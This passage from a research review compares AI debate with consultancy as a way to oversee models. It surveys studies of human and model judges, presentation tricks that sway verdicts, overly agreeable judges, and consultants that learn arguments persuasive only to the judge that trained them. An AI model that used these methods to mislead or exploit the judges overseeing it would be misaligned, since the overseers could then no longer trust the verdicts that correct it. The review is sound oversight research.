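| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Debate ended 10 points ahead overall. It led by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also tested the difference between the two groups directly and found that it was not significant (p = 0.13), so these results do not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

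Consultancy also worsened judges' calibration, leaving them more confident than their accuracy justified. Their Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.266 to 0.335, well above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231.

The consultancy results are more informative when split by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

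| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agreed with the judge | 135 | 100% | 90% |
| Right, disagreed | 83 | 0% | 75% |
| Wrong, agreed with the judge | 90 | 0% | 19% |
| Wrong, disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49% |

When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up. Overall, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. A judge's acceptance alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.34, which would raise a 50% probability that the answer is right to 57%. In the human consultancies about hidden stories, the ratio was about 2.2.

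The comparison also depends on the share of consultants who are right. If the judges' behaviour stayed the same, consultancy would match debate's 70% once 70% of consultants were right. With 90% right, consultancy would reach 79% and beat debate by nine points.

In the published version of their paper, Rahman and colleagues add a second subject, claims about climate change. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, which puts the climate gap at about 4. If consultants choose their own side and are usually right, the gap would be smaller even if debate helped judges just as much. So the two gaps are comparable only if consultants were right equally often on both subjects.

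The COVID-19 comparison has its own weakness, because the judges in the debates were more practised and probably more careful than those in the consultancies. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started with about the same accuracy as the consultancy judges, which suggests that they did not know more about COVID-19, but careful readers may learn more from any argument.

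### A larger study finds a benefit from debate

Two studies from October 2026 avoid the problem of practice by giving each person a single debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Someone who wrongly believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief of this sort.

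Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words. The two sides wrote each turn at the same time, so neither could answer last. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who read a debate and then judged the claim it was about. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates what people learned. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised its score by almost nine points. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would have barely changed its score. The debate group's final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.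 The study therefore shows that people improved after debate, but is much weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

Other results from the study also support a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the debate group with participants who read a debate before joining a group discussion, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right. Confident verdicts were right more often, at 74% for those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

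Combining several judges' verdicts helped more than having the judges discuss them. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, 65.3% of the group verdicts were right after the debates, up from 45.8% before. Discussion among the judges after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%. AI judges gave mixed results, and some became less accurate after debate.

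### Another finds that presentation can sway the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes through presentation. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote either the honest or the dishonest side's speeches in one of four ways meant to make the case more impressive but no sounder.

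Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, and those who named the culprit received a bonus. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This shift is measured against an unaltered debate, so moving the advantage from one side to the other would change the result by about 17 points. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant alone, so the study doesn't show which technique works best, or whether each of them works.

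The figure may be higher than in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. This is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but it does not measure how much effect a typical rewrite would have. The study also did not test whether debaters would discover these techniques during training.

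People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side's argument had seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people may also be quicker to call an argument biased once they have decided against it. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference is also hard to interpret, because the verdicts may have shaped the explanations.

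Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so some of the 22-point difference could be because one pair was easier to solve. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories.

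### How the results fit together

The conclusions of the two October studies sound opposite, but the studies tested different things. One compared people's verdicts before and after a debate. The other compared verdicts in debates that differed in presentation. It had no consultancy group, so it gives no reason to prefer a single advocate over a debate. A debate can give the judge useful information even if skilful presentation can still push the judge toward the wrong verdict.

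The effects are large enough to suggest a problem. Suppose judges are right 58% of the time when both sides argue plainly, roughly as in the study with 507 people, and the 8.6-point shift carries over. Accuracy would fall to about 49% if only the dishonest side used these techniques, eliminating the benefit of debate, and rise to about 66% if only the honest side did. Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate, so nobody knows whether the effects would cancel. The case where both sides use the techniques is the one most worth testing next, because in training both debaters would normally be copies of one model with the same reason to learn them.

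Overall accuracy also varied widely between the experiments. Judges of human debates about hidden stories were right 84% of the time, judges of COVID-19 debates 70%, and the people who each read a single debate in the October studies between about 50% and 60%. The questions differed in difficulty, so the comparison is imperfect. But the judges who did best had advantages that designers could copy. They could rely on the quotations being genuine, they could question both sides, and they learned the correct answer after every session. The COVID-19 judges could ask questions but could not check sources, and the judges in the detective study could only read.

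Practice with feedback may explain much of the difference. Players in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game also learned to interpret silence that way. The two best judges of the hidden-story debates judged 36 between them and were right every time. Someone who judges a single debate on an online platform can't develop that kind of skill, so the October studies are better evidence about the public than about supervisors trained by a company.

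Persuasive debaters don't necessarily make judges less accurate. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, again about hidden texts, in which human judges of debates were 88% accurate. The low scores all came from judges who could not check much of what the debaters claimed.

### Did the judges allow for selection?

These four studies recorded what judges believed about the answer, but did not ask what judges expected the advocate to show if that answer were true or false, so they could not measure whether judges modelled how an advocate chose its evidence. In the Stick Contest, Barnett and colleagues did ask people what they expected a contestant to show, which let them connect those expectations with verdicts.

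The hidden-story experiment comes closest to showing that judges thought about the advocate. Michael and colleagues told judges only to work out which answer was right, and let them decide how to treat a debater's behaviour. The judges usually turned sharply against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. They also said consultancies were harder to judge because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. So they knew the consultant might be misleading them, but it is not known how far they corrected for this.

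The COVID-19 results have more than one possible explanation. Judges accepted 63% of wrong answers from consultants and became overconfident, as judges would if they took the evidence at face value. But judges who understood that the consultant had selected its evidence could have made the same errors if they thought it was usually right, or if they underestimated how good a case GPT-4o could make for a falsehood. Checking whether the judges' written explanations of their verdicts mention missing evidence might help to distinguish these possibilities.

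In the study with 507 people, consultancy did not change judges' accuracy, which could mean that judges ignored the consultant or that right and wrong consultants swayed them equally. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and by bias they meant the style of the argument. A judge can recognise a showy argument without wondering which facts the speaker left out.

A direct test would need only a small change to these designs. The experimenter could show every judge the same three supporting documents, truthfully telling some judges that the advocate had picked them from five and others that it had picked them from 50. Judges who allowed for selection would be much more confident when the advocate had picked from five, while judges who took the documents at face value would be equally confident either way. Farina and colleagues used an urn experiment to measure how much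 people correct for selection, but nobody has yet reported the same measurement for people judging an AI's arguments.

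## Training and checking AI judges

A language model can be trained on thousands of cases with known answers, far more than a person could judge, so it can learn how much weight to give an advocate's case. Most of the model judges that researchers have tested were ordinary assistants given a prompt, without this training, and some of them agreed with nearly every lone advocate. This affects how we should interpret comparisons of debate and consultancy.

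### Learning the selection rule from resolved cases

Take the advocate with five documents who may show up to three. Suppose developers collect 10,000 old disputes whose answers have since come out, half of them true claims, and have the advocate argue for the claim in each one. From the chances calculated earlier, the results should look roughly like this:

| Documents shown | True claims | False claims | Share that were true |
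|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 389 | 1,638 | 19% |
| 1 | 1,296 | 2,048 | 39% |
| 2 | 1,728 | 1,024 | 63% |
| 3 | 1,587 | 290 | 85% |

The shares in the last column match the selection-aware judge's beliefs. A model that learns these shares will give the right answers even if nobody tells it how many documents the advocate had or how the advocate chose among them.

Training can teach the model these shares with a logarithmic penalty, like the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges:

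penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the right answer)

In the one-document cases, a model that always gives the claim a 67% probability, as a face-value judge would, receives an average penalty of 0.83, while one that answers 39% receives 0.67, the lowest average possible. Real transcripts contain arguments in words, so the model also has to learn which features of an argument tend to accompany true claims, which takes many more cases than learning from document counts.

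What the judge learns depends on its training cases. If nine in ten of the claims it later judges are true, it should give a claim an 85% chance of being true after seeing one document, not the 39% it learned in training. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the odds, but a change in the advocate is harder to notice. A judge trained with an advocate that chose from five documents would be badly overconfident if a later advocate could choose from 50. Developers also have to train the judge on questions that people can already answer, and hope that the advocate argues the same way on questions they can't.

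Prompting an untrained judge takes fewer resources than training one. The developers can state in the instructions that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and chooses its own quotations. If the model follows the instructions, this corrects its starting odds. But the instructions don't show how strong a case this particular consultant can make for a wrong answer.

### Untrained judges in 2024

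Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories the judge couldn't read, as Michael and colleagues had. GPT-4-Turbo played both the advocates and the judge. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, and transcripts could be at most 900 words long. To make the advocates more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most convincing.

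The judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after consultancy, 76% after debate and 92.5% when it could read the whole story. It became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more from the extra effort than consultants with the right one.

The judge's habit of agreeing explains much of the poor result for consultancy. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, the speaker called the judge "way too exploitable by consultancy". Half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge that agrees with 90% of them must accept at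 least 80% of the wrong answers. It can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the evidence is. In general, when half of the consultants are wrong,

highest possible accuracy = 150% − share of consultants the judge agrees with

for any judge that agrees at least half the time. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge cannot agree with both sides.

Also in 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and four models of varying strength judged them, the weakest being Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

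Kenton and colleagues also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argued for the answer it chose. Judges were equally convinced whether that choice was right or wrong. Acceptance by such a judge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a developer who used it as a reward would reinforce the consultant's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. When the same model had to defend its choice against an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

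Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. They also suspect that the judges had little training in judging, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, and they suggest training judges on debates.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues trained an AI judge for the hidden-story questions. Before training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even when the consultants had not yet practised, and it was overconfident when asked for probabilities. They therefore trained it on verdicts that people had given in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They also measured how much probability the model assigned to each debater's name as its next word. These probabilities were better calibrated than the ones it wrote down.

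This judge learned to imitate human verdicts rather than to predict true answers. If the human judges did not fully account for how the consultants selected evidence, the AI judge probably did not either. But the human judges knew that half of the consultants were wrong, so the AI judge could learn from their verdicts not to agree by default.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Over training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 0.000001). A separate model trained as a consultant also became more persuasive. The rate at which the judge accepted its answer rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became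 no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried two setups in which a pair of consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads each consultant's speeches separately and the researchers combine the two scores. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together.

| What the judge reads | Judge right |
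|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, read separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Combining two scores can cancel a judge's general tendency to agree. Suppose a judge gives 90% to a consultant with the right answer and 80% to one with the wrong answer. It accepts both when it reads them separately, but it would choose the right one if the scores were compared. The judge in the experiment no longer had much of this tendency, because it accepted even the fully trained consultant only half the time. The four-point gain more likely came from taking into account how good a case the same model could make for the other answer, as in the both-sides test.

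Seven points of the nine-point gap between one consultant and debate therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, without any replies. The judge was as accurate after debates with a single turn, in which neither side could reply, as after debates with two. Either these small debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge did not use their refutations.

### Training the judge and the advocate together

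A 2026 version of the digit experiment studied a judge that adapts to the advocate, an AI. It used small pictures of digits, clothing and common objects. Each picture was cut into 36 cells, and the judge could see four. In consultancy, the advocate named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In debate, the advocate chose two and an opponent chose the other two. The advocate could name anything, so the main measure was how often it named the right thing.

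One set of judges had learned only from random cells and did not change during the experiment, which made them face-value judges. As the consultant searched harder for cells that would convince them, their accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across the six sets of pictures. In debate, their accuracy stayed within about four points of where it started. When both advocates searched as hard as possible, accuracy was 5 to 23 points higher in debate than in consultancy.

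Another set of judges was trained against the advocates. For each picture, the advocates chose their best moves against the current judge, which was then updated towards the true label. With this training, debate no longer had a lead over consultancy. When the judge could see what the AI had named, the consultant named the right digit 94.4% of the time. The figure was 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule, and 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. On a harder set of clothing pictures, consultancy reached 75.5% and two-turn debate reached 75.4% to 76.2%.

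The trained judges mostly believed whatever the AI named. Training can reasonably lead to this trust, because the AI chose the name that would score highest with the judge. If the judge marks down a false name whenever the cells show that it is false, the true name scores highest in most cases, so the judge can usually believe the name it is given. As in Demski's worry about a trusted first debater, this works only while the judge keeps penalizing the falsehoods it can detect.

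The experiment has some limits as a test of debate. The advocates facing the trained judges tried at most 1,296 of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells, while those facing the fixed judges could search every set, so part of the improvement may come from facing weaker advocates. Random cells were also unusually informative, far more so than random lines from a long report would be. Averaging a fixed judge's answers over every possible set of cells did about as well as debate.

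### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles to test whether debate makes a judge's verdicts a more accurate reward for training a stronger model. The stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. Neither copy had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The judges had no special training. They could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the difficulty was checking whether the solution was correct.

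The score below gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions, so approving everything does not pay.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
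| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, which raised the score for consultancy.

Debate helped in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the gpt-oss pair, that share was 82% after consultancy and 31% after debate. Once a critic had spoken, that pair's judge tended to summarise the two speakers instead of checking the solution. This pattern is plausible but needs further testing, because it rests on only five pairs.

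Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later replies made no measurable difference, as with the single-turn debates of Arnesen and colleagues. One independent critique may be enough for labelling finished work. The experiment did not train any model on the labels, so it doesn't show whether the critics would remain as reliable once they could earn a reward.

Judges that already know the answer have less to gain from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also reports how AI models judged the debates about science and technology. GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before the debates and 90.4% after them (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Panels of three to seven model judges did not significantly improve on their members' earlier verdicts.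 When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

### How much of debate's lead comes from trusting judges?

If debate beats consultancy partly because judges take a lone advocate at face value, a more sceptical judge should narrow the gap. In the five-document example, an opponent adds 16 points to a face-value judge's accuracy but only two to a selection-aware judge's. The experiments show a similar pattern. In Khan and colleagues' work, debate led consultancy by 22 points when GPT-4-Turbo judged and by ten when people did. The lead was nine points with the judge Arnesen and colleagues trained, although they also used weaker advocates. In the picture experiment, the lead disappeared once the judges had trained.

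Other factors also explain part of the lead. A second advocate gives the judge new evidence, which helps even a judge who reasons perfectly. This probably explains most of the seven points in the experiment with paired consultants, because that judge was no longer inclined to agree. In the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 was too sceptical at first and rejected many correct solutions. Debate helped mainly by persuading it to accept them, so excessive trust can't have been the problem there.

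Opponents may also change what an advocate learns, because a speech without evidence may persuade a judge on its own but look weak beside one with evidence. During training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters increased the number of words they quoted from the story by 96%, while their consultants, who had no opponent, reduced theirs by 70%. By the end, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

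A judge can also agree too often because it expects assistants to be right, even if it takes into account how the evidence was selected. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could train one judge only on how often consultants are right, and another on full transcripts with their answers. If the first did as well as the second, the problem was the expectation. Until somebody runs that comparison, a reasonable guess is that about half of the 22-point lead in 2024 came from GPT-4-Turbo's readiness to agree, for either reason.

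### Do language models discount interested sources?

A model that has never judged a debate may still have learned from ordinary text that salespeople exaggerate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this against a model of how a rational listener should treat advice. The model assumes that a speaker cares about

λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own gain)

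where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. The more a statement would gain on this measure, the more likely the speaker is to make it. The listener then works backwards from the statement to the truth, as the pragmatic listener did in the Stick Contest.

For example, suppose a friend weighs their own gain and the listener's equally, and the listener would gain 1 from a good product and lose 1 from a bad one. With one plausible setting for how closely the friend follows these incentives, a friend who earns no commission recommends 73% of good products and 27% of bad ones. A recommendation then raises the listener's belief that the product is good from 50% to 73%. If the friend earns a commission worth 4, they recommend 99% of good products and 95% of bad ones, and a recommendation raises the listener's belief only to 51%.

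Wu and colleagues gave language models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The judgments of models that answer without extended reasoning closely matched people's (correlations above 0.9) and came fairly close to the rational ones (above 0.78). Reasoning models matched the rational judgments less well (0.32 to 0.72). On 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives improved it substantially.

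A high correlation shows that a model ranks sources sensibly, but the model could still trust all of them too much. In a separate guessing game, two models relied less on another player's deliberate advice than on an answer they had secretly observed. But when researchers asked them to reason step by step, the models usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved about a third of the way.

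In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose adding a step before the judge weighs the evidence, in which a model infers whether somebody meant the evidence to deceive and warns the judge. They tested this on false claims with invented supporting evidence that was hard to disprove. Without a warning, such evidence raised GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest claims from 1.9 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. They report that warnings consistently reduced the shift in belief.

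As in the both-sides test, the warning's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears for deceptive evidence than for honest evidence. In a debate with assigned sides, both debaters want to win, so a judge who correctly infers their motives still has to find out which of them is right.

Models can draw conclusions that the evidence does not justify, even when every item is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported claims more than 65% of the time. Their defence checks whether any item directly supports the claim and gives the model the result before it decides. This raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points in the four models they tested it on.

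The check suits claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name. It would be too strict for a claim that follows from several items together. For those claims, the judge can ask the advocate to state each connecting step as a separate claim, then check those steps too.

### Signs that a judge is failing

Developers can look for some failures without knowing any right answers. For example, a judge may believe the advocate whichever side it had to argue. If a consultant argues for each of the two answers to every question in turn, the judge's confidence in the consultant's answer should average 50%, because exactly one is right. An average of 80% means the judge is too trusting. A judge that answers 50% to everything would pass too, so developers should also run the test suggested for human judges, and check that the model becomes less confident when told that the advocate picked the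 same documents from a larger pool.

Verdicts that change with speaking order are another warning sign. When both debaters write each turn at the same time, developers can swap the order in which the judge reads their arguments. Khan and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind in model judges, and ran every judgment both ways to offset it. If swapping changes 20% of verdicts, at least 10% of all verdicts across the two orders are wrong, because the two verdicts in each changed pair cannot both be right. Rerunning the debate with a different first speaker, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, also tests how order affects the arguments, whereas swapping the reading order tests only its effect on the judge.

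The most serious warning sign is that the judge's accuracy falls as the advocates get stronger, and measuring this requires questions with known answers. Developers can easily produce stronger advocates by having the model write more versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. They can then plot the judge's accuracy against how often the advocates win. If accuracy falls, further training of the advocates will probably make the verdicts worse, and the judge needs retraining on the new transcripts first. Steady accuracy is not fully reassuring either, since Arnesen and colleagues' consultants became more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate.

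To find out what those consultants had learned, the researchers showed their arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The original judge and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debaters were most persuasive, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This suggests that much of the consultants' new skill worked only on the judge used to train them.
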